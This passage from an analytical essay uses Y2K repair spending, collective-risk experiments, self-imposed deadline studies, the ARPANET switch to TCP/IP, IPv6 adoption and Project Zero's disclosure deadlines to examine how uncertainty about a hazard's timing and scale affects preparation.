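| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private sector worldwide | $200 billion |
| IDC, 1998 projection | World, 1995–2001 | $300 billion |
| IDC, later estimate | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

There was no common method for estimating the cost of the repairs. Many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code, which would have been far too high once tools had cut the price to cents. They also had to decide whether to count new equipment they would have bought a few years later anyway. Thomas puts the world total at $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that this estimate "is not well evidenced".

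The repairs were expensive but rarely ruinous. The $300 billion that IDC projected was only 3 per cent of worldwide spending on information technology, and companies met much of the cost by postponing other projects. Umpleby heard that repairs usually cost less than 1 per cent of an organisation's operating revenue. Large multinational banks reportedly spent $200 million to $600 million each, according to the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). The IDB itself had fewer than 2,500 employees and spent $17 million.

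To compare countries, the coordinators divided each one's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for its number of computers. The index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and was about $195 in the United States and $97 in Italy. The coordinators argued that countries more dependent on computers needed more complicated repairs, and that late starters paid less for the same work.

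The index leaves out all spending before 1999. The early starters had done much of their work by then, so the full gap was probably wider. IDC estimated that the US spent $34 billion in 1999, about a quarter of its estimate for total US spending. If that is right, Americans had already spent most of the money by the time Quiggin thought the evidence was decisive.

After the date passed, IDC estimated that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, including up to $41 billion in the United States. IDC inferred this from the experience of countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers*. The chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission told *New Zealand Herald* reporter Barton that the comparison was flawed because those economies depended much less on technology. Even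 IDC's estimate of the overspending is less than a quarter of its estimate of total world spending, far short of Quiggin's "most".

### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation can look unnecessary afterwards, because the harm it was meant to prevent never came. In BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, Tipping, a former minister who spent New Year's Eve 1999 in the Cabinet Office, called the UK's preparation "a case of a job well done". Anthony Finkelstein, a professor of software engineering, compared this reaction to that of a man who sells tiger repellent on a London high street and points out that none of his customers has been hurt.

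We would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had removed a serious fault or the fault had never been serious, so the quiet cannot show whether the repairs were needed in places that did a lot of them. Faults that people found before the date are better evidence. Britain's Ministry of Defence admitted that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP's exploration arm told its consultants that finding one error on its oil platforms had justified its whole programme, though Thomas, who reports this, employed the consultants.

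The forecasts are poor evidence that the repairs were needed, because people also used them to get the repairs done. In an earlier paper, Umpleby describes the manager of a large British project who thought the effects would be small but kept this from his superiors because he needed their support. Thomas also says that people exaggerated the threat, partly to attract attention and speed up repairs. A frightening forecast may prompt the repairs that prevent the disaster, which gives people who want repairs a reason to exaggerate.

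Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, compared the spending to fire insurance in *Y2K aftermath* (2000). He argued that people shouldn't regret buying insurance just because their house is still standing. But he conceded that companies perhaps spent too much, and the comparison does not show how much insurance is worth buying.

One way to judge whether a repair was needed is to compare its cost in advance, C, with the expected cost of waiting, p × (R + D), where p is the chance that the system fails, R is the cost of an emergency repair and D is the damage until that repair is finished. Suppose a shop can replace its invoicing program for $5,000. If it waits, it has a 20 per cent chance of a failure that would require a $2,000 repair and $1,000 of extra work writing invoices by hand. Waiting costs 0.2 × $3,000 = $600 on average, so the shop should wait. Suppose a bank can repair its systems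 for $400 million, and otherwise faces a 50 per cent chance of losing $5 billion. Waiting would cost it $2.5 billion on average, so it should make the repairs.

### Why overspending was safe for managers

The manager who makes this decision may have different incentives from the organisation. Quiggin points out that anyone who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would gain little by being right, but would risk being blamed for any breakdown that people attributed to the date. Someone who recommended repairing everything ran almost no risk, because the programme would be seen as a success if nothing went wrong.

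The prospect of lawsuits made the imbalance worse. In Quiggin's account, American juries had little sympathy for organisations that ignored a known risk, however improbable. The year 2000 fault was easy to explain to a jury, and a complete repair was possible, though expensive. An organisation was unlikely to be sued for spending too much on repairs, but if it had chosen to wait and its systems then failed, it would almost certainly have lost in court.

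Company directors had the same reasons as officials to prefer overspending on year 2000 repairs, especially when the repairs cost less than 1 per cent of revenue. This weakens a common defence of the spending. In Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Representative Stephen Horn argued that federal agencies had spent their money well because private companies had spent heavily too, and their boards would not have allowed waste.

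Quiggin thought this also explained why English-speaking countries, which rely more on lawsuits, spent the most. The index only partly supports this, since Sweden ranked first. The Senate committee also noted that some analysts put Denmark and the Netherlands level with the United States in spending per person. Sweden had the most telephones per person of the 50 countries in the index, so dependence on technology may explain its spending better than fear of lawsuits does.

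Officials responsible for budgets had more reason to be sceptical. According to cabinet papers reported by The Canberra Times, the Australian Treasury told the cabinet in March 1999 that a foreign ministry paper on the threat was "overly pessimistic" and that the economic effect would probably be small. The government still spent A$544 million. Quiggin proposed giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, though he doubted that even this would have prevented the overspending.

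*A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) describes year 2000 work as an unexpected case of acting before the extent of a danger is certain. Its supporters included corporations and governments that routinely oppose the same approach to environmental problems such as global warming. Incentives that reward action can end a long delay, but they can also keep people working after the useful repairs are finished.

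### Banks, embedded devices and small firms

The case for repair was strongest for critical financial systems. They used dates constantly, one fault could affect every account, and repairs after a failure would have taken too long. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who led the US effort, said that many organisations had managed with late, improvised repairs, but that the major banks had needed several years to work through millions of lines of code. Even Quiggin's original paper excepted "a few mission-critical systems" from fix on failure, the policy of repairing systems only after they fail. His blog post *Y2K*, written 25 years after the date change, repeats the exception. He and his critics disagree mainly about how many systems it should have covered.

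For embedded devices, early testing was worthwhile, but much of the later checking probably was not. A British government report estimated that there were about 7 billion embedded systems in 1996. The early forecast that 2 to 3 per cent would fail implied 140 to 210 million failures, while the final forecast of 0.001 per cent implied about 70,000. Only testing could have shown that so few would fail, and a few of the faults might have been dangerous.

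Forecasters also often failed to ask what effects a failure would have. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that basic telephone service was unlikely to be disrupted immediately even if nobody repaired the networks, though billing and maintenance might suffer.

Much of the waste came from duplicated work. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a clearing house for test results because it could not verify them, so hundreds of hospitals and research institutes wrote to the same suppliers and received the same evasive answers. Sharing test results would have saved money without leaving dangerous equipment unchecked.

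Most small firms were right to put off year 2000 repairs. They could write invoices by hand for a few days, and their suppliers were often already preparing the patches they needed. But a shop could safely wait only if its bank and telephone company had made their own repairs in time.

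## How certainty about the date and the target changes group effort

An organisation has a reason to spend less than the group needs from it when its safety depends on what others spend, as a small shop's did before 2000. Economists and biologists study this problem with the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group loses heavily unless its members' total contributions reach a target. Experimenters can hide the target or the date from players and measure how much they still give, which nobody can do with a real hazard.

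### A known target

Suppose ten players must together contribute 100 units to prevent a disaster, and each player loses 15 units if the group falls short. If everyone gives 10, the group just reaches the target. A player who gave less would save at most 10 units but lose 15, and any extra contribution would be wasted, so nobody can do better by changing only their own contribution. Game theorists call this stable situation a Nash equilibrium.

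Giving nothing is also stable. If the other nine players give nothing, the tenth would have to pay 100 to avoid a loss of 15. Each player is willing to give 10 only if they trust the others to do the same.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the best-known laboratory version in 2008. Six players each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, half of all their money, they kept what they had left. Otherwise they faced a 10, 50 or 90 per cent risk of losing it, depending on the version of the game. Most groups missed the target, and even at a 90 per cent risk only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018).

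For some groups, giving little was sensible. A player who gives a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player's €40 is worth €36 on average at a 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent, so giving paid only at the highest risk. Groups also tended to miss the target narrowly, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (2012). This is the worst possible result because the players have given up money and still face the risk of losing the rest.

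Later groups with a known target and a 90 per cent penalty mostly did better. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) repeated the game without mentioning climate change, and more than 65 per cent of the groups succeeded. In a 2025 experiment, *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, groups gave an average of 121.88 tokens towards a target of 120. Nine out of ten groups succeeded in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025).

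Communication may explain some of the improvement, because Hurlstone's players could tell one another what they planned to give. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, in which the software forced three "poor" players to give the maximum for three rounds while three "rich" players gave nothing. Once the players could choose for themselves, the rich still gave much less. When players could announce non-binding pledges, the rich offered to make up the difference and groups avoided the loss far more often.

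### An uncertain target

Suppose the target in the first example is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 150 units, and the players learn where only after they contribute. Within that range, each extra unit raises the chance of success by 1 in 100. That is worth 1.5 units to the ten players together, but only 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 to the player who gives up the unit. Each player therefore gains by giving less, however much the others give, so contributions fall to zero.

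In this version, the group also has little to gain. To be certain of success, it would need to contribute 150 units, which is as much as its members would lose together in a disaster. But giving collapses even when cooperation would clearly benefit the group. If the range is 75 to 125, the group could spend 125 to avoid losing 150, yet an extra unit is still worth only 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to its giver.

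*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates that full cooperation is stable only if the range is no wider than X ÷ (c − b), where X is each player's loss in a disaster, c is the cost of a unit, and b is the benefit a unit brings its giver whether or not the group reaches the target. In the example above, b is zero, so the limit is 15 ÷ 1 = 15 units.

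They tested the formula on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. Everyone lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than its target. The limit was therefore 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips. The average target was always 150 chips, more than the 100 cheap ones available to a group. Players made non-binding pledges before they bought, and a computerised wheel picked the actual target at the end.

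| Target in chips | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of success. When the width doubled from 10 chips to 20, the range passed the limit and every group failed. Players gave more than the zero that self-interest predicts, but with the widest range most gave either nothing or only the ten cheap chips.

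*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an earlier experiment that varied what players knew about the target and the size of the loss. Cooperation collapsed when the target was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. This fits the formula, because a player who doesn't know how bad a disaster will be can use the average loss for X and still knows how much giving is enough.

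Scientists may be able to locate a target more precisely as a hazard gets closer. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such an update can help a group that started out uncertain. They put 240 players in groups of six, gave each player $40, and had them play ten rounds. Some groups knew that the target was $120, and the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned, without advance notice, that the range had narrowed to $84–156 or to $108–132.

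Groups that always knew the target had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups that never learned more about it. The vaguer warning made no difference (38 per cent). Players gave clearly more after the more precise warning, and their chance of success was 61 per cent, but with only ten groups in each version, this improvement in success could be luck. Only two of the ten groups that received the more precise warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, although this would have cost each member only $2 more than a fair share of $120.

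These groups' 42 per cent chance of success is much better than the near-total failure of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with a wide range, partly because one range began at zero and the other did not. When a target may lie anywhere from $0 to $240, every dollar raises the chance of meeting it, and the $101 that these groups gave on average gives a 42 per cent chance. When it lies between 100 and 200 chips, the first 100 chips do not raise the chance at all. An uncertain target is therefore less discouraging when partial effort brings partial protection, as it does for a company that repairs its most important systems first.

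Players might also pay to find out where the target is. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models this choice in groups of eight. It proves that the information is never worth more to its buyer than the cost of contributing. A player who doesn't buy it can always contribute, so the most it can save is a wasted contribution. When the information cost a tenth as much as contributing, groups succeeded more often than they did without it, but when it cost the same, they succeeded less often.

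The same paper describes an experiment by Xu and Stangenberg (2025) in which players could buy exact information about the target. Groups reached the target more often when players could buy this information, and more often still when they could see who had bought it. When the information was shared, one informed member could guide the whole group, and groups began to cooperate at lower levels of risk. But some players left others to buy it.

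### An uncertain date

An unknown date affects players differently. Fernández Domingos and colleagues kept the target at 120 units and the average length of the game at ten rounds, but in two versions a dice roll decided when the game ended. In the mildly uncertain version, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after round 8 and after each later round. In the more uncertain version, the chance was one in five, starting after round 6. Each of these is a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet.

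Players who didn't know which round would be last gave earlier. Groups succeeded about as often under mild uncertainty as when the last round was known, but less often when uncertainty was greater. Fewer players gave exactly their fair share of 20 units, and more gave well above or below it. In the groups that succeeded, players tended to match what the others had given in the previous round.

These results are less bleak than those for uncertain targets, and part of the drop in success comes from groups having less time. A group that gave 12 units a round, enough to finish in round 10, would run out of time in 59 per cent of the more uncertain games (1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59). To be certain of finishing, it had to reach the target by round 6, which meant giving 20 of a possible 24 units a round.

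The players also knew how much was enough and the earliest round in which the game could end, which gave them a date to work towards. People facing a real hazard may lack these advantages. For example, nobody replacing encryption knows the earliest possible date of Q-Day.

A known date doesn't make people start early either. Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that in theoretical models, players who know when the disaster will come should delay their contributions. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, modelled how strategies spread when players imitate successful ones. At low risk nobody gave, and at high risk groups could settle on giving enough. At intermediate risk, however, groups did better if they could give over several rounds, because players could respond to one another.

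*Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) reports the most encouraging results, from tests of 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines. Groups of four played 20 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In each round, each player divided 20 units between a private account and a shared pot that grew by 60 per cent. In two versions, each round had a 10 or 40 per cent chance of a check. If there was a check and the group had given fewer than 60 of its 80 units that round, every player lost everything earned so far.

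Across all versions with checks, players gave 27 per cent more than players who faced none, and their giving rose over time while the other players' giving fell. They gave about as much when the chance of a check was 10 per cent as when it was 40 per cent. They gave even more when the required amount could be anything from 50 to 70 units, which seems to contradict the finding that uncertain targets ruin cooperation.

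The size of the possible loss probably explains the difference. Each player gets back 0.4 of every unit put into the pot, so a player who gives one unit loses 0.6. Within the range, an extra unit raises the chance of passing a check by 1 in 21, and the chance of a check is at most 40 per cent. At that maximum, a player gains on average from giving if they have at least 0.6 × 21 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 32 units to lose, which takes only a round or two to earn. A bigger loss also raises the limit in Barrett and Dannenberg's formula.

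Experience of disaster had mixed effects. Swedish players gave more from the start, but before the first check Filipino players gave no more than people who faced no risk. Groups that narrowly failed a check gave much less in the next round and only later gave more. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson suspect that players thought another check was unlikely so soon. A near miss can therefore cause brief complacency before it prompts more effort.

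### From players to firms and states

These experiments used small sums and mostly students, and many compared only about ten groups per version. Similar results in several countries make it unlikely that the findings are specific to one laboratory or culture. But the experiments are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size, and a government cannot work out how precisely it needs to forecast a hazard from the exact range of uncertainty at which cooperation failed among German students.

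The players also had few ways to hold one another to their promises. Firms can write repair dates into contracts, and regulators or business partners can punish delay, as Visa prepared to do by fining banks. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when a target is very uncertain, fear of the hazard will not be enough and countries need this kind of enforcement, citing the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty as an example.

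Another difference is that a firm that repairs its own systems keeps much of the benefit. Suppose, in the first example, each unit contributed also saves the contributor 0.9 in private losses, whatever the others do. The limit on the width of the range becomes 15 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 150 units. The range of 50 to 150 is only 100 units wide, so full cooperation is stable again. This may be why uncertainty about how many chips would fail did not stop companies from repairing their systems before 2000. They were mostly protecting their own invoices and production lines, whereas a country that cuts greenhouse gas emissions shares most of the benefit with others.

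Real decisions can also be harder than the games. The players believed the odds they were given, but firms and states argue over whether a hazard exists at all. Unlike the players, managers spend their organisation's money rather than their own, and they may leave before the hazard arrives.

### One planner with an unknown date

When the date is unknown, even a single planner with nobody to free-ride on can't be sure of finishing a repair in time. Suppose a hazard that has not yet arrived has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.9ⁿ, so a five-year repair that starts today has a 0.9⁵ = 0.59 chance of finishing in time, and a three-year repair has a 0.73 chance. Each year of delay multiplies the chance by 0.9.

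| Start of work | Three-year repair finishes in time | Five-year repair finishes in time |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| In one year | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| In five years | 0.43 | 0.35 |

At this rate, the average wait for the hazard is ten years. If the planner knew the hazard would arrive in exactly ten years, a five-year repair could start at any time in the next five years and still finish in time. If the planner knows only the average, even a repair started immediately has a 41 per cent chance of finishing too late, and each year of delay increases that chance.

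An unknown date strengthens the case for starting early, but it also gives the planner less reason to hurry. If the hazard has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, someone who puts off the work for a year has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster that year, and a manager who will be in the job for three years has a 73 per cent chance of leaving before the hazard arrives.

The motive is weaker still in a group. Suppose ten organisations would each lose 15 if a shared five-year repair is late, and any one of them can delay it by a year. The delay lowers the chance of finishing in time from 0.59 to 0.53, which raises each organisation's expected loss by about 0.9 and the group's by about 9. An organisation that can save 1 by waiting will therefore wait. If they all knew the hazard would arrive in exactly five years, each would lose 15 from the same delay, and none would choose it.

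Waiting can still be sensible if it makes the repair faster. If new tools due in a year would cut a five-year repair to three years, a planner who waited for them would finish in four years instead of five. That would raise the chance of meeting the deadline from 0.59 to 0.66. Late starters on year 2000 repairs gained in this way.

The hazard rate may also change over time. Suppose it is 2 per cent a year for the first five years and 20 per cent in the sixth. A five-year repair that starts now has a 0.98⁵ = 0.90 chance of finishing in time. If it starts a year late, it is also exposed to the sixth year's risk, and the chance falls to 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. How much a delay lowers the chance depends on the hazard rate near the end of the work, so a low rate today is a poor reason to put off a long repair.

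### Which work to do first

Toby Ord (2014), writing for the Global Priorities Project, considered what planners who start early should do first about existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about its form or how to prevent it, so they may spend years on the wrong problem or on work that others would have done anyway.

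Ord thought some kinds of work were more valuable when done early. One is setting the direction of an effort, because correcting a mistake costs less before much money has been spent on it. Training and recruitment also bring benefits for longer the sooner they start. Work in which each stage depends on the one before may need an early start too, because extra people cannot do all the stages at once. In Year 2000 repairs, for example, programmers had to find a program before fixing it and fix it before testing it.

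Ord suggested that research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growing the effort or setting its direction might be worth ten times as much now. These rough judgements assumed decades to prepare. In replies to the essay, a reader objected that people need some concrete research to rally around, and that they learn things from doing it that they cannot learn from planning. Ord had already accepted part of this by allowing for early research that shows whether a danger is real or attracts more people to work on it.

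Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do more direct work early. If a danger arrives soon, only people working now can help, but if it arrives late, many more people will have time to work on it. If work has diminishing returns, each unit of work therefore does more good when the danger arrives soon.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a hazard arrives soon, after people have done 10 units of work on it, and an 80 per cent chance that it arrives later, after they have done 100. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1 divided by the total work done. A unit aimed at the early case is then worth 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02, and one aimed at the later case is worth 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.008. Work on the early case is therefore worth two and a half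 times as much, even though that case is only a quarter as likely.

His own example compared work on the safety of human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work on AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates and used the medians. By those estimates, the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and it would receive a tenth as much work in total. Extra work on the early case was therefore worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much as extra work on the later one.

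When Cotton-Barratt instead assumed that work done now attracts more work later, the advantage reversed, and work on the later case was worth about one and a half times as much. The estimates also varied widely. Multiplying all the lowest ones in the first calculation gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. He concluded only that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value and that people might be neglecting the early case.

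His assumption about diminishing returns suits the search for an unknown fix better than the installation of a known one. Someone with a list of 500 faulty programs knows roughly how much work remains, and fixing the last program may matter as much as fixing the first. The hazard-rate calculation is the better guide for a known fix.

Cotton-Barratt also explained why people might avoid preparing for an early arrival even when it was worthwhile. If someone correctly gives it a 1 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, people looking back will probably think the chance was close to zero all along. He wrote that it is hard to ask anyone to spend 20 years on work that will very likely look like a waste of time.

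## Deadlines that people set for themselves

When a hazard has no known date, people can set their own deadline for fixing it. Some of these deadlines have worked almost as well as a deadline that comes with the hazard, while others have had little effect.

### Experiments on individuals

For two decades, the best-known evidence that imposed deadlines help came from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), by the behavioural scientists Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In the experiment it described, 60 students each proofread three documents with 100 errors apiece. They earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost $1 for every day they were late. Students with weekly deadlines reportedly corrected 136.1 errors on average, compared with 71.1 for students with a single deadline after three weeks.

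These figures are not reliable. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson found in the data file that 18 of the 20 students with a single deadline had corrected exactly the same number of errors in each of the three documents as another student. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, had asked for the retraction.

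In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (2025), the economists Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people and doubled the payments and penalties. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did so. But neither self-imposed nor weekly deadlines measurably changed how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Many participants never finished, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, though a nearly identical trial a year earlier gave the same result.

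An earlier field experiment by the same economists was even less favourable. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020), students had two weeks to put up to three long lists of words into alphabetical order. They earned $15 for each list completed by its deadline and nothing for late ones. Students with only the final deadline completed 47.0 per cent of the lists, those with evenly spaced deadlines 40.6 per cent, and those who could set their own 36.8 per cent. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence against self-imposed deadlines than against evenly spaced ones.

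The spaced deadlines did change when people worked. Completions jumped just before each one, and by the deadlines for the first two lists, students with spaced deadlines had finished at least as many as the other students. But the students without intermediate deadlines kept working and overtook them. Many students started close to a deadline, made a mistake and had no time to correct it, and those who gave up on one list rarely attempted the next. An early deadline also prevents people from leaving the work for a less busy day.

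Hyndman and Bisin describe a similar result from Burger and colleagues (2011), who offered students $95 for logging 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60 per cent succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40 per cent did when they also had to meet weekly targets.

Everyone in these three experiments faced a final deadline, so the experiments tested whether intermediate dates help people meet it. *Procrastination and the non-monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion* (Knowles, Servátka and colleagues, 2022) compared having a deadline with having none. The researchers invited people to complete an online survey that would earn money for charity. People responded most often when they had no deadline and least often when they had a month, which they seemed to take as permission to put it off. Many people responded early when they had either a week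 or no deadline.

These findings suggest that having a deadline is not always better than having none. However, the participants worked alone and did not need to know when the others would finish. Organisations that exchange data need this information, and a common date can provide it.

### Switching off the old ARPANET protocol

In the early 1980s, computers on ARPANET used a protocol called NCP. Its replacement, TCP/IP, could connect them to other kinds of network, unlike NCP. The two protocols were incompatible, so a computer that used only NCP could not communicate directly with one that used only TCP/IP.

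*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) gave each site until January 1982 to start work and until 1 January 1983 to finish. Most computers were supposed to be using TCP/IP by July 1982, and the last conversion was due in November. Until the changeover, a few relay computers that used both protocols would pass messages between the computers that had switched and those that had not.

Postel estimated the burden on these relays by multiplying the number of computers that used only NCP by the number that used only TCP/IP. If the 200 existing computers had split evenly, the result would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. But a computer that ran both protocols needed no relay, and Postel expected so many sites to run both that the figure would peak at 85 × 45 = 3,825 in September 1982. Running both protocols was extra work for a site, but everyone expected that work to end within a year.

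The software existed before the deadline was set. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, spent almost five years getting programmers to write versions of it for as many operating systems as possible. In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (Cerf, 2009), a message to a mailing list on internet history, he recalled that he began pushing for a compulsory switch from NCP only once those versions existed and many had passed tests with one another. Managers also shut off NCP across the network twice during 1982 to show that they could.

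A notice at Carnegie Mellon University, preserved in *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (Nedved and Wactlar, 1982), warned users of one such shutdown. The network would reject all NCP traffic for 48 hours from 13 December, and users would be unable to communicate with computers that had not switched protocols.

Many sites were still unprepared. *Summary of Smallberg Surveys* (Westine, Smallberg and Postel, 1983) reports that 83 of 315 computers (26 per cent) accepted a remote login over TCP/IP on 7 December 1982, and 103 of 314 (33 per cent) did a week later, during the shutdown. No more than 89 per cent could be expected to, because some computers did not offer such services at all.

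The managers enforced the date anyway. Andrew Malis, who wrote the code that blocked NCP, describes New Year's Day 1983 in *Question* (Malis, 2020), another message to the mailing list. He spent the day in the network's control room, cutting off NCP at one site after another and answering calls from unhappy site managers, who had received many warnings. A site that needed more time could ask DARPA, the defence research agency that funded the network, to add it to a list of exceptions. Malis reconnected the sites on that list.

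*Who Talks TCP?* (Smallberg, 1983) reports that by 22 February, 181 of the 234 computers officially listed as offering remote login over TCP/IP accepted a connection. Alex McKenzie, another ARPANET engineer, wrote that the conversion was complete by June. The network therefore finished the change up to six months after its deadline, and the sites that were late had an immediate reason to catch up.

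### IPv6 without a cut-off

Engineers designed IPv6 in 1998 because the existing system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Since 2008, Google has recorded the share of its users who connect over IPv6. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that this share first passed half on 28 March 2026, when it reached 50.10 per cent.

Other measures of IPv6 use are lower. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, put worldwide use at 43 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services matching IPv4* (2026). In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the network engineer Randy Bush noted that IPv6 made up only about 10 per cent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks pass data to one another. These figures are compatible, because Google counts people who use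 its services, while the exchange's figure covers data of every kind. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) points out that adoption also varies widely between countries, which is hard to see in a single worldwide figure.

A network that adopts IPv6 early usually has to keep IPv4 as well, because its users still want to reach services that have not changed. Even at 50 per cent adoption, few networks can switch IPv4 off. Suppose running both costs a company $100,000 a year. If everyone will drop IPv4 in two years, moving now costs $200,000 in total. With no cut-off, the company pays every year until the last partner it cares about has moved. Waiting costs less, especially because address sharing lets many devices use one IPv4 address.

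The missing date is only part of the explanation, because no authority could have enforced one across the internet. If a standards body had announced a worldwide end date for IPv4, a network that complied would have put itself at a disadvantage by losing contact with every network that did not.

### Deadlines for software flaws

Software flaws allow a closer test, because researchers can record when a company learned of a flaw and when it released a patch (a corrected version of the software). Companies that learn of a flaw privately can leave it unfixed for months while their customers don't know about the danger.

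Since 2014, Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, has set companies a deadline for fixing them. It tells the company responsible about a flaw and publishes the details after 90 days, whether or not a patch exists. Publication embarrasses the company and can help attackers exploit the flaw, so delay does more harm once the date has passed.

In January 2015, Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. This showed that the team would not move the date even for one of the largest software companies, but it also left users exposed for two days with no obvious benefit. The following month, Project Zero introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that had a patch scheduled.

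*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) covers 346 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021. Companies fixed 294 of them (85 per cent) within 90 days and another 34 during the grace period, and took longer over the remaining 18. The average time to a fix also fell, from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Compliance was high, but there was no comparison group without a deadline, and software companies may have been getting faster anyway.

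*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compared flaws that had become public with flaws that had not. Disclosure multiplied the chance that a company would release an outstanding patch at any given time, known as the hazard rate, by almost two and a half. If a company had a 2 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any given day, the average wait would be 50 days. Disclosure would raise the chance to nearly 5 per cent and cut the average wait to a little over 20 days.

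That result measures what happens after disclosure, while a deadline is meant to hurry companies before it. It still shows that companies want to avoid publication, which is why the threat works. But attackers also learn of the flaw when it is published, so the result does not show that publishing early makes users safer overall.

A patch protects a computer only after the owner installs it, and deadlines for installing patches have been less successful. In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using. It ordered civilian federal agencies to repair each one by a stated date, normally within two weeks for newly identified flaws. Other organisations could use the catalogue but did not have to follow it.

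The security company Bitsight scanned organisations around the world and reported a median repair time of 174 days for flaws in the catalogue and 621 days for others (*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, 2024). The dates explain only part of this gap, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are using, which would prompt some owners to act even without a date. The median of 174 days is still many times longer than two weeks. Most of these organisations faced no penalty from CISA for being late, and many may never have looked at the list.

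### When flaws arrive faster

By late 2026, AI was finding flaws faster than people had, and organisations that hurried to install patches had caused their own outages. A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to use a flaw, but it also leaves less time to check that the patch works.

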